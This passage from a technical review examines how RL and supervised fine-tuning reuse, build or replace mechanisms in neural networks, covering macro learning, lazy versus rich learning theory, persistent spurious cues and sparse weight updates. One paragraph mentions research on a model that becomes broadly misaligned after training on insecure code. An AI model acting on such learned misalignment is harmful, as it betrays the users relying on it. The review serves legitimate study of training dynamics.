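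The model could write at most 256 tokens, and the harder problems have no step-by-step solution that short. To solve them, the model has to combine steps, for instance by replacing `bae` with `a` in one step. Abdulsalam and colleagues call a combined step like this a macro. They gave the pretrained model 1,024 attempts at each of 80 problems.

| Steps beyond the token limit | Solved by the pretrained model in 1,024 attempts |
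|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 18.75% |
| 2 | 6.25% |
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 0% |

After RL, the model solved some problems at every level within 16 attempts. Early in training, its successful solutions consisted mainly of single replacements. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single replacements by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most of the macros it used had appeared at earlier checkpoints, so the model was reusing shortcuts rather than finding new ones by chance each time.

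Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy on its own successful solutions with ordinary SFT. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. The difference comes from what each method does with failed attempts. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and a shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. GRPO makes the shortcut more or less likely in proportion to

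$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G - n}.$$

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and six failures, GRPO discourages the shortcut because it appears in a smaller share of successes than of failures (1/4 − 6/12 = −0.25). SFT on successful solutions excludes the failures, so it trains the model to imitate the shortcut in one of the four examples.

To build macros, RL needed a model that had practiced carrying out several string-shortening steps in a row during pretraining. When pretraining contained the same overall share of these steps but fewer of them in a row, RL produced far fewer macros.

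In such a small model, each macro is a fixed string that the model could memorise. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment in which Qwen3-4B simplified logical circuits. After SFT taught it to remove one logic gate at a time, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro.

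The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't have memorised particular strings. Nine circuits also tested a simplification that training had never required, and the model applied it correctly in seven of them. The SFT model applied no simplifications that it hadn't been shown.

### Whether RL elicits or builds

The review of reward modelling cites a formal argument that RL of this kind can't make progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer. This is true of any single problem, because failed attempts all get the same reward, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. But training on easier problems may change the model enough for it to solve problems it never could at the start.

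Suppose a hard problem requires three macros, and the original model produces each one in 1% of attempts. All three appear together about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly fail. If RL on easier problems raises each macro to 50%, all three appear in one attempt out of eight, and at least one of 16 attempts succeeds 88% of the time. RL has only strengthened macros the model already used occasionally, but the model can now solve a problem that no realistic amount of sampling would have solved at the start. Abdulsalam's training problems allowed this kind of progress, since 60% of them had a step-by-step solution that fit within the limit.

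*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) shows another way to overcome the same obstacle. The method uses many samples to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds a teacher model's guidance on a few of them, and continues with RL once some attempts succeed. This improves pass@256 more consistently than RL alone. But some of the new reasoning comes from the teacher, so the method is partly distillation.

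Most studies that favour elicitation had little chance of detecting such gradual construction. Du's main run lasted 600 steps, while macros began to spread only after about 5,000 iterations in Abdulsalam's small model. Training steps aren't equivalent across models, but the two experiments followed a similar order, in which an early phase made existing behaviour more reliable and a slower phase improved problem solving. Du's 29 problems were also easy enough to solve without learning anything new. The findings are therefore compatible, and elicitation describes short RL runs on familiar problems better than long runs on problems that reward new combinations of steps.

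A macro is new behaviour, but Abdulsalam and colleagues identified it from the model's written steps and did not examine the model's circuits. When the model makes one replacement at a time, it can write bc and read it back before the next step. To replace bae with a directly, it has to either do the equivalent of two replacements inside the network or learn the pair as a new rule. If the intermediate symbol c can be recovered from the activations just before the model writes a, and changing it changes the answer, RL has joined two old mechanisms in sequence. If c is absent, RL has probably added a separate rule that bypasses them.

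## How the match between old and new tasks affects reuse

Jain's models counted one letter by counting another only when the training strings made this possible, and Abdulsalam's model built macros only after it had been pretrained to carry out several steps in a row. In both experiments, the outcome depended on how well the old mechanism suited the new task. Theorists have worked out this dependence exactly for networks much simpler than a language model.

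### Lazy and rich learning

In a network with one input and two weights, $y = v\,w\,x$, the hidden weight $w$ turns the input into a feature, and the readout weight $v$ turns the feature into an output. Here $v$ starts at 0, and the network has to learn to output 1 when the input is 1. If $w$ starts at 10, gradient descent in small steps raises $v$ to about 0.1 and leaves $w$ almost unchanged. If $w$ starts at 0.1, both weights end near 1, so $w$ grows tenfold.

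The network that started with a large $w$ only had to learn to use a feature it already had. Theorists call this lazy learning. The weights $\theta$ stay so close to their starting values $\theta_0$ that the model behaves like its linear approximation,

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top(\theta - \theta_0).$$

The gradients at $\theta_0$ act as a fixed set of features, and training only determines how they are combined. In rich learning, the features themselves change, as in the network that started with a small $w$.

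Fine-tuning can reuse some of a model's internal mechanisms while replacing others. Pretraining leaves large hidden weights on the features that the old task needed and small ones on the rest, so the same network can be lazy about old features (barely changing them) and rich about new ones (changing its representations to learn them). *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) therefore gives pretraining and the later task separate settings for richness. It uses "fine-tuning" only for cases where the network learns the later task lazily, but in practice fine-tuning can fall anywhere between lazy and rich learning.

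### What an old feature costs

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, studied this middle ground in diagonal linear networks. Such a network predicts $\sum_d \beta_d x_d$, so its behaviour is linear in the inputs, but it builds each weight $\beta_d$ from two layers:

$$\beta_d = v_d^+ w_d^+ - v_d^- w_d^-.$$

Each input $x_d$ counts as one feature. The positive and negative pathways start equal, so every $\beta_d$ is zero before pretraining. The absolute scale $c = w^2 + v^2$ measures the size of the starting weights, and the relative scale $\lambda = (w^2 - v^2)/c$ measures how they are divided between the layers. $\lambda$ ranges from −1, with all the weight in the readout, to 1, with all the weight in the hidden layer.

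After pretraining, Anguita and colleagues keep the hidden weights, adding the two pathways together, and reset all the readout weights to a chosen value $\gamma$. They then train on the new task until the network fits it perfectly. When there are fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit. The central theorem identifies the one that training reaches, which is the one with the lowest total cost $\sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d)$, where

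$$q_k(z) = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{4}\left(u\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\,u + 1 - \sqrt{1 + u^2}\right), \qquad u = \frac{2z}{\sqrt{k}},$$

and

$$\sqrt{k_d} = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + (\beta_d^{\text{old}}/c)^2}\right) + \gamma^2.$$

This penalty comes from where the weights start and the path that gradient descent takes from there, not from a term added to the loss. Pretraining affects the penalty only through $\beta_d^{\text{old}}$, the feature's weight in the old task. A larger old weight gives a larger $k_d$, which lowers the penalty for using the feature again.

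Suppose the initial scale is $c = 0.01$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both zero, and the new task could give a feature a weight of 1. If the feature also had a weight of 1 in pretraining, then $\sqrt{k} = 0.02 \times (1 + 100.005) \approx 2.02$, and the penalty is about 0.23. If pretraining never used the feature, then $\sqrt{k} = 0.04$, and the penalty is about 1.81, roughly eight times as large.

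This preference matters only when more than one solution fits the data. Suppose an old feature and an unused one always have the same value in the fine-tuning data, so the examples require their weights to sum to 1 but don't determine how that sum is divided. The preferred solution gives 98% of the weight to the old feature. If the two features differ in other examples and only the unused one predicts the correct output, the network has to use it, however strong the preference for the old one.

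How the penalty grows with weight size also affects reuse. In the same setting, raising the new weight from 1 to 2 multiplies the penalty by 3.5 for the old feature and by 2.4 for the unused one. A squared penalty would grow by a factor of 4 and an absolute penalty by a factor of 2, so the penalty is closer to squared for the old feature and closer to absolute for the unused one. Squared penalties favour many small weights because they penalise large ones disproportionately, while absolute penalties favour a few large weights. With these settings, the network therefore draws on many of its old features and adds few new ones.

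### Four regimes and the tasks that suit them

Changing the starting weights changes how strongly the network prefers what it already has. The formula gives these costs for a new weight of 1:

| $c$ | $\lambda$ | $\gamma$ | Feature used in pretraining | Unused feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.48 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 1.81 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | 0 | 2.15 | 4.11 | 1.9 |
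| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 | 1.02 |

Only the ratios can be compared between rows, because multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change which solution has the lowest total penalty. With large starting weights or a large readout, pretraining hardly affects which solution the network finds.

Anguita and colleagues use two measures. The first is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the new weight grows by 1%, which ranges from 1 (a preference for few features) to 2 (no such preference). The second is the percentage change in the penalty when the old weight grows by 1%, which ranges from 0 (pretraining is irrelevant) to −1 (the penalty is inversely proportional to the old weight). They prove that the sum of the two measures always lies between 1 and 2, so a network can't have the strongest preference for few features and the strongest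 preference for old features at the same time.

| Regime | Effect on fine-tuning | Task that suits it best |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Finds a few features, old or new | No overlap with the old features |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Reuses old features broadly with little change | The same features as before |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Selects a few of the old features | A small subset of the old features |
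| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Spreads weight over all features | None of these three |

The last column shows how well the networks generalised from limited data. Selecting among old features makes generalisation worse when the new task needs all of them. If the task needs only one in ten, a network that broadly favours all its old features uses up training examples ruling out the other nine.

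In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) had already described the regime in which a network selects among old features, which they named nested feature selection. They analysed the limit of very small starting weights divided equally between the layers, where the two measures add up to 1. In their simulations, a diagonal network first learned a task with 40 active features and then one that used only some of them. The new task was not much easier to learn when it used fewer of the 40, unless they scaled all the weights down after pretraining. Anguita and colleagues added the effects of the starting scales and replaced the earlier simulations of generalisation with a formula. They derived the formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and its predictions matched the results of networks they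 trained.

When pretraining used too little data to learn the old task exactly, a negative relative scale could help even if the old and new tasks used the same features, because it let the network correct features it had learned badly. Faithful reuse therefore requires good old features as well as overlap between the tasks. This fits the idea from the fine-tuning studies that a weak starting ability leads to more rewiring.

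### Tests in image networks and a small transformer

To test the theory in a deeper network, Anguita and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset and fine-tuned it on the other two. They mimicked a negative relative scale by shrinking the starting weights of every stage except the last. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory suggests for a new task that needs only some of the old features. Larger starting weights throughout the network reduced accuracy, and a smaller readout improved it when the number of examples was moderate. Some settings did not rank in the predicted order, but the differences among them were not statistically significant.

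After fine-tuning, the activations in the last layer occupied fewer dimensions than before, and nearly all of those dimensions came from pretraining. Selecting among old features should produce this pattern. Anguita and colleagues could not control how many features the image tasks shared, so as a rough substitute they also fine-tuned the network on photographs of house numbers, which resemble the pretraining images less. Smaller early weights helped there too, and pretraining seemed to help less.

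Lippl and Lindsey found that weight-scaling settings may not carry over from one architecture to another. Scaling down the weights after pretraining improved their ResNet, but scaling in either direction made a vision transformer worse. The transformer already showed the signs of nested feature selection without any adjustment.

The transformer experiment by Anguita and colleagues comes closest to controlling the overlap between old and new tasks. They pretrained a transformer with a single hidden layer on addition and multiplication modulo 33, 145 and 194, where only the remainder after dividing by the modulus is kept. They then fine-tuned it on nine moduli: the three from pretraining, three that share prime factors with them (55, 87 and 97), and three that share none (49, 127 and 169). They describe the fine-tuning task as addition in one place and multiplication in another. Across 25 seeds,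 shrinking the initial token embeddings generally lowered the error, and the moduli with no shared factors were noticeably harder.

Shared factors could matter because a model can compute a remainder modulo 55 from remainders modulo 5 and 11, and it may have learned to track both for 145 and 33. However, Anguita and colleagues did not compare the model with transformers trained from scratch on each modulus, so 49, 127 and 169 may simply be harder. They also did not look inside the transformer for the components that compute these remainders.

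### What the theory leaves out

The formula predicts how well a network generalises but does not directly describe its circuits. In a diagonal network, a feature is a single input with its own weights, so "reusing a feature" has only one meaning. But a language model's induction circuit consists of several heads that depend on one another, and training could keep the previous-token heads while replacing the heads that read from them.

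Resetting the readout is a larger departure from practice. It sets every feature's contribution to zero before fine-tuning begins, so an old feature affects the output again only if the new task needs it. Dream and most other retrained language models keep the old readout, so the old mechanisms still affect the output when retraining begins. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trained a diagonal network from its complete pretrained weights. With small steps, the network fitted the new task and largely kept the old features that the task did not need, but with large steps it lost many of them. The fate of unneeded features therefore depends on step size as well as the match between the tasks.

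Diagonal networks also have no non-linear function between their layers. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) proves a related result for networks that have one. If the readout weights adjust much faster than the hidden ones, fine-tuning can supplement the old features, learning one new feature while keeping all the old ones. The number of examples required does not grow with the number of old features.

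Both training stages in these theories use the same kind of loss, but the tasks differ in which features predict the answer. Lippl and Lindsey suggest extending their work to tasks with different objectives.

### Why a bad cue can survive fine-tuning

Reuse can be unwelcome. For example, a network may have learned to recognise objects by their usual background, and developers may hope that fine-tuning on better data will stop it. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning can do this, using a cue they controlled. They added a small box to images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and made the box's position depend on the class. They trained networks on a mixture of images with and without boxes, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes.

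The table gives percent accuracy for networks that had boxes in 80% of their original training images. In the last column, the box stays in place but the picture behind it comes from another class, so a high score means the network relies on the box.

| Training after the cue was learned | No box | Correct box | Box in a random place | Picture swapped, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
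| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |

On clean images, ordinary fine-tuning seems to have worked. But when a box appears, the network still follows it and largely ignores the picture.

A model can keep a cue detector when the fine-tuning data lacks the cue, because the update to the weight connecting the detector to the output is proportional to the detector's activation. If no fine-tuning image contains a box, the activation is zero and so is the update. Training other features may disturb the detector, since they share weights with it, but the loss doesn't favor removing it. If the new images had boxes in random places, following the boxes would cause errors, and the gradient would push the model to rely on them less.

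Lubana and colleagues found two exceptions. Fine-tuning broke the network's reliance on the box when the learning rate was large, and also when the box had predicted the class perfectly in the original training. In the second case, the network had learned to ignore the pictures entirely, so it had no mechanism that worked on images without boxes and had to learn one.

They relate these results to the shape of the loss. They conjecture that the networks before and after fine-tuning use different mechanisms if the loss rises to a barrier along the straight line between their weights, even after allowing for neurons that have merely swapped places. They proved this for a simplified case with one hidden layer, and it held in their experiments. Two networks with different mechanisms can sometimes be joined without a barrier, so the absence of a barrier does not show that the mechanisms are the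 same.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the method in the last row, turns the conjecture into a training objective. It rewards a barrier between the new weights and the old ones, and pulls together the average activations for images with and without the cue. The result is impressive, but unlike the other methods in the table, this one uses images with boxes during fine-tuning, and some of its advantage may come from that extra information.

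Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both networks' performance intact. This definition tests behaviour, so the results show that a network still relies on the box after fine-tuning, but the network could in principle do so through different components.

### Old dependencies in language models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar link between loss barriers and strategies in text classifiers. Their fine-tuned models fell into clusters, with barriers on the straight line between the weights of models in different clusters but not between those in the same cluster. The clusters generalised differently on specially designed test sentences. This supports the idea that barriers separate mechanisms in language too, but the comparison is between fine-tuned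 models, not with the model before fine-tuning.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested persistence more closely by swapping instruction data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model separately on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The result was the same for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each of which other developers had trained on the same two instruction sets.

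Itzhak and colleagues report scores for three biases in the base models, all between −0.03 and 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. After the original instruction tuning, the score for one of these, which measures how beliefs affect judgements of valid arguments, was −0.32 in OLMo and 0.50 in T5. Pretraining seems to have determined which tendencies instruction tuning would bring out, rather than simply creating biases that persisted. The models also differ in architecture and size, and T5 learned mainly by filling in missing stretches of text, so the comparison doesn't show which aspect of pretraining was responsible.

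Instruction data can also make a model newly reliant on an old feature. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that this happens when a model trained on insecure code becomes broadly misaligned. On this account, the pretrained model already represents some general factor that happens to accompany the code, and the gradient does not distinguish a feature that explains the examples from one that merely occurs with them. The theory of diagonal networks similarly predicts that if an old feature and a new one fit the examples equally well, nearly all the weight goes to the old one. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) documents another unwanted association, between sentence structures and subject areas, in models that had been through many rounds of training and alignment, which evidently did not prevent it.

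By contrast, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) shows that a language model can lose a learned rule without a change of objective. Small models learned a rule for matching pronouns to gender during next-token training. The rule survived in all nine runs on simple children's stories, which often support it, but in none on web text, although one web run ended just short of the threshold for survival. In some of the web runs, the rule appeared and then collapsed, and the models fell back on a competing tendency. More data per parameter affected how far the rule declined, but never whether it survived. The rule failed to last where the text rarely supported it and provided another cue for prediction. Lubana's box was different because training on the clean images never penalized following it.

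### How well a particular model suits a new task

The match between old and new tasks also depends on what a given model happened to learn, as Yang and Park (2026) showed in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 six-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on the same statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared as an arbitrary string, so a model had to infer the map from the statements. They then fine-tuned the models to give the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities, using examples from either the Americas or the rest of the world, but never both together.

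The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy after fine-tuning on questions that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%. The runs whose weights changed least tended to generalise best, although the correlation of −0.40 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation.

Yang and Park then penalised changes to the internal map during fine-tuning. Without the penalty, a typical model scored 89% on new questions of the kind it had trained on, whether or not it could handle mixed regions, because models with a poor map fitted the task by reshaping the map. With the penalty, scores ranged from 10% to 86%, and the high scorers were mostly models that also generalised to mixed regions. When Yang and Park instead trained two poor models to copy a good model's activations, accuracy on mixed questions rose to 27% and 28%. Copying the good model's output probabilities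 left it at 7%. Pythia-160M, a small language model, showed a similar gain on questions requiring two steps, from 25.6% to 40.3%, but only when it copied activations from deep layers.

Two models trained from different random seeds might reach the same pretraining loss but need very different amounts of change to their circuits to learn the same new task. If a study compares circuits before and after a change of objective in only one pair of models, any difference it finds may therefore reflect the seed rather than the new objective.

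In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether large language models learn lazily. They took public models from before and after a stage of training and compared each later model with the prediction of a linear approximation around the earlier one. The KL divergence between the trained model and this approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four stages of RL, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two stages of SFT. By this measure, RL mostly recombined existing features and SFT did not.

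The contrast is large, but the models came from different developers and differed in data and training length. A linear approximation also fails for any model whose weights move far enough. Showing that the objective causes the difference would require SFT and RL runs that start from the same weights and move equally far from them.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems of different difficulty. Rewards rose mainly on problems that the model could already solve fairly often. After 512 steps on hard problems, the model solved 69.9% of a set of olympiad problems at least once in 128 attempts, up from 68.8% before training. After 512 steps on easy problems, it solved 66.4%. With longer training on hard problems, the model solved steadily more of the problems that the original model had always failed, but it forgot some of the easy ones, and the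 linear approximation began to break down. These results fit the idea that hard problems need features the model lacks, though the changes after 512 steps are small.

### Predictions for a change of objective

Extending these ideas to a new objective assumes that the match between old and new tasks affects reuse in the same way when the loss changes. If so, training on the new loss should keep the existing mechanisms that lower it, add what is missing, and remove an old mechanism only if it causes errors. Kong's task-compatibility hypothesis is an informal version of part of this.

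| Change | Predicted outcome | Tested so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token to masked prediction, answer determined by earlier text | Old circuit preserved | Partly. Dream still needs edges it shares with Qwen on IOI, but edge overlap does not separate the tasks as predicted |
| Next-token to masked prediction, answer depends on later text | Old circuit supplemented with heads that read later tokens | No. Catruna and Radoi found such heads only in models trained from scratch |
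| SFT on data that an old shortcut fits | Shortcut reused | Yes, in Jain's small transformers |
| SFT on data where an old cue never appears | Reliance on the cue survives | Yes, in image networks (Lubana and colleagues) |
| RL on problems the model often solves | Features change little | Partly, in public models (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| RL on problems the model almost never solves | New features, with some loss of old skills | Partly, from scores and the failing linear approximation |
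| New objective with data that contradict an old rule | Rule replaced or made dormant | Only without a change of objective (*Natural Ungrokking*) |

None of these tests varies the objective and the match separately, but an experiment on a small model could. Researchers would first train the model by next-token prediction to rely on a cue, such as a rare word that usually precedes a certain answer. They would then continue training copies of it on three versions of a new dataset, in which the cue is absent, appears at random, or points to the wrong answer. For each version, half the copies would keep the next-token objective and half would switch to masked prediction. Researchers would then remove the heads that originally read the cue to test whether those heads still control the answer. If the match decides what survives, results should differ across the three datasets but be similar for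 the two objectives. If masked prediction removes the model's reliance on the cue even where that reliance never increases the loss, the change of objective has its own effect.

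## How the size and direction of the updates affect reuse

In Rofin, Varre and Flammarion's diagonal network, smaller training steps preserved more of the old features. If language models behave similarly, the size of an objective's updates could partly determine whether it preserves or replaces mechanisms, regardless of how much the old and new features overlap. RL and SFT are a natural comparison because they change the weights very differently.

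### Most stored weights stay the same after RL

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after RL, counting a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 10⁻⁵. RL left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for SFT. Even after more than 8,000 steps of RL, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged.

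Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The changes also had nearly full rank, so a few directions per matrix could not summarise them. Even 5% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model is 350 million, and with changes spread this widely, RL could have affected every attention head and MLP.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. With PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, the resulting model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the fully trained one. Every weight in the two models agreed to within 10⁻⁴. They conclude that the other weights hardly matter to training. But if most of RL's changes are smaller than 10⁻⁴, the original model would pass the same test, so the agreement may be weak evidence for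 this.

The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on how a change is defined. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the 10⁻⁵ threshold and found that 77% of the weights in DeepScaleR-1.5B had not changed during RL. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted any difference in the stored value as a change and found that 54% of the same model's weights were unchanged. By this stricter count, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged across a range of models, and SFT left 0.6% to 19%. RL usually leaves more weights unchanged than SFT, but Wu and colleagues list one SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and one RL model with only 47%.

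### Rounding hides small changes

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases changes smaller than about 0.00006. Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each step. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight near 0.02 would have to move in the same direction for about 60 steps before its stored value changed. These small steps add up only if training keeps a more precise copy of the weight.

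In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in float32, which is more precise than bfloat16. The models performed just as well, but the updates were no longer sparse. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate. Many of the apparently unchanged weights therefore receive updates during RL that are too small to show up in bfloat16.

Rounding alone can't explain the difference between RL and SFT, since developers store both kinds of model in the same format. RL's updates must also be smaller, or cancel out more often. The optimiser also has a strong effect on sparsity, according to work by Mukherjee and others cited in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026). That is plausible because Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so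 a weight with a small gradient can move as far as one with a large gradient. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which leaves many weights almost where they were.

### Training on the model's own responses

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training text. A model needs little change to learn from a response to which it already gives a high probability. If this is right, SFT on such responses should also leave most weights unchanged, and methods usually grouped with RL should change most weights when the model gives the responses a low probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can be used to test the second prediction because it trains on a fixed set of responses.

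| Training | Responses close to the model's own? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Yes | 91% |
| The same, with new answers in each round | Yes | 69% |
| DPO after SFT on similar data | Yes | 81% |
| SFT on other responses | No | 7% |
| DPO on unfamiliar responses | No | 8% |

The source of the responses predicts the result far better than the choice between SFT and DPO. Removing the KL penalty from an RL run barely affected the share of weights left unchanged (68.8% compared with 69.8%). However, the rows come from different models and amounts of training, so the comparison is not controlled.

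### Where in the weight matrices the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the structure of the pretrained weights. Each RL step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. Some directions in weight space affect the outputs strongly and others weakly, so a step with a small effect should lie mostly along the weak ones. Rounding then hides the smallest weight changes.

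Measuring these directions in a large model takes a lot of computation, so they instead approximated each weight matrix by its few strongest components and labelled the largest entries of the approximation as principal weights. RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict and barely rotated the matrices' strongest components, while SFT rotated them much more. Updating only the principal half of the weights slowed RL down, but updating only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed normal training.

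Which weights change is partly predictable from the starting model. In one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues compared the sets of weights changed by five RL runs with different data and methods. The average overlap between the sets (Jaccard index) was about 0.58, versus 0.43 expected by chance.

To test whether the structure of the weights causes this pattern, they rotated or reordered the weights of two layers without changing the model's outputs. The changes in those layers then overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than chance would predict. However, rotation spreads what one weight did over many others, and reordering the heads changes what each position in the matrix does. Overlap by position would fall to chance under almost any explanation of the pattern, so the test does little to support this one.

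Two runs can also change the same weights in different directions. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of RL models trained from the same starting point and found that their updates were almost orthogonal in every layer. Averaging the weights of two such models produced a model that was worse at GSM8K's word problems than the two were on average, while averaging two SFT models produced a better one. The starting model may therefore influence which weights RL changes without determining the direction in which they change.

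### A bound on the gradient

Zhang and colleagues look for an explanation in how strongly each weight affects the model's own responses. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let

$$h_i(x,y) = \frac{\partial \log \pi(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

be the sensitivity of that log-probability to weight $\theta_i$. The Fisher information of the weight is the average squared sensitivity over responses that the model itself generates:

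$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[h_i(x,y)^2\right].$$

It depends on the model and the prompts but not on any reward or demonstration. The bound follows in three steps.

First, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, raising some must lower others, so the average of $h_i$ over the model's own responses is zero. Second, the expected gradient for either kind of training can be written as an average over those responses, with the sign chosen so that following it improves the objective:

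$$g_i = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[a(x,y)\,h_i(x,y)\right].$$

For RL, $a$ is the reward minus its average for the prompt. For SFT on demonstrations with distribution $\nu$, the gradient is the average of $h_i$ over demonstrations. Reweighting the model's responses by $\nu/\pi$ gives the same average, and subtracting 1 changes nothing because $h_i$ averages to zero. So $a = \nu(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x) - 1$. Third, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

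$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[a(x,y)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{F_i}.$$

Two factors limit the size of a weight's expected gradient. One is the signal scale, which depends on the objective and its data but is the same for every weight. The other is the weight's own sensitivity, measured by its Fisher information. If the signal scale is moderate, a weight with little Fisher information must have a small expected gradient.

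### An example with two responses

Suppose a prompt has one right and one wrong response. The model gives the right one a probability of 0.01, and the demonstrations give it 0.5. For SFT, $a$ is 0.5/0.01 − 1 = 49 for the right response and 0.5/0.99 − 1 ≈ −0.49 for the wrong one, so the signal scale is

$$\sqrt{0.01 \times 49^2 + 0.99 \times 0.49^2} \approx 4.9.$$

For RL with a reward of 1 for the right response and 0 for the wrong one, the average reward is 0.01, so $a$ is 0.99 and −0.01:

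$$\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99^2 + 0.99 \times 0.01^2} \approx 0.1.$$

With only two responses, the bound is exact. The gradient on the correct response's logit is 0.49 for SFT and 0.0099 for RL, about fifty times smaller. SFT makes a large update towards a response that the model almost never gives, while RL rarely samples that response and so has little to reinforce.

The difference doesn't last, because the SFT signal falls to zero once the model gives the right response half the time and so matches the demonstrations. By then the RL signal has reached 0.5, the maximum for a reward of 0 or 1. GRPO also narrows the gap from the start by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which brings the scale of the RL signal to about 1 in any group with both successes and failures.

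SFT on a model's own correct answers produces small updates only on problems that the model already solves fairly often. In the example, if the demonstrations are such answers, they all contain the right response, and the signal scale for SFT rises to about 9.9. For a single prompt, this gradient points in exactly the same direction as the RL gradient but is 100 times as large, because filtering out the failures removes the factor of 0.01.

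For long responses, the bound allows enormous SFT gradients, but it isn't evidence that they occur. If each of 100 tokens is only 1.1 times as likely in the demonstrations as in the model, the ratio $\nu/\pi$ for the whole response is about 14,000. Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size between weights, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily produce a small update. Zhang and colleagues note that their bound applies to one step's expected gradient, not to the total change in a weight.

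### Training a thousandth of the weights

In practice, Fisher information is a good guide to where learning can happen. Zhang and colleagues estimated it for every weight in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using 800 of the model's own responses. The top 1% of weights by Fisher information included 47% of the top 1% by RL gradient size. They then froze all weights outside the top 1% by Fisher information throughout RL training and measured accuracy on MATH-500, where the original model scored 22.7%.

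| Share of weights trained | Most Fisher information | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7% | 23.2% |
| 0.1% | 51.4% | 23.9% |
| 1% | 55.0% | 31.1% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 47.6% |
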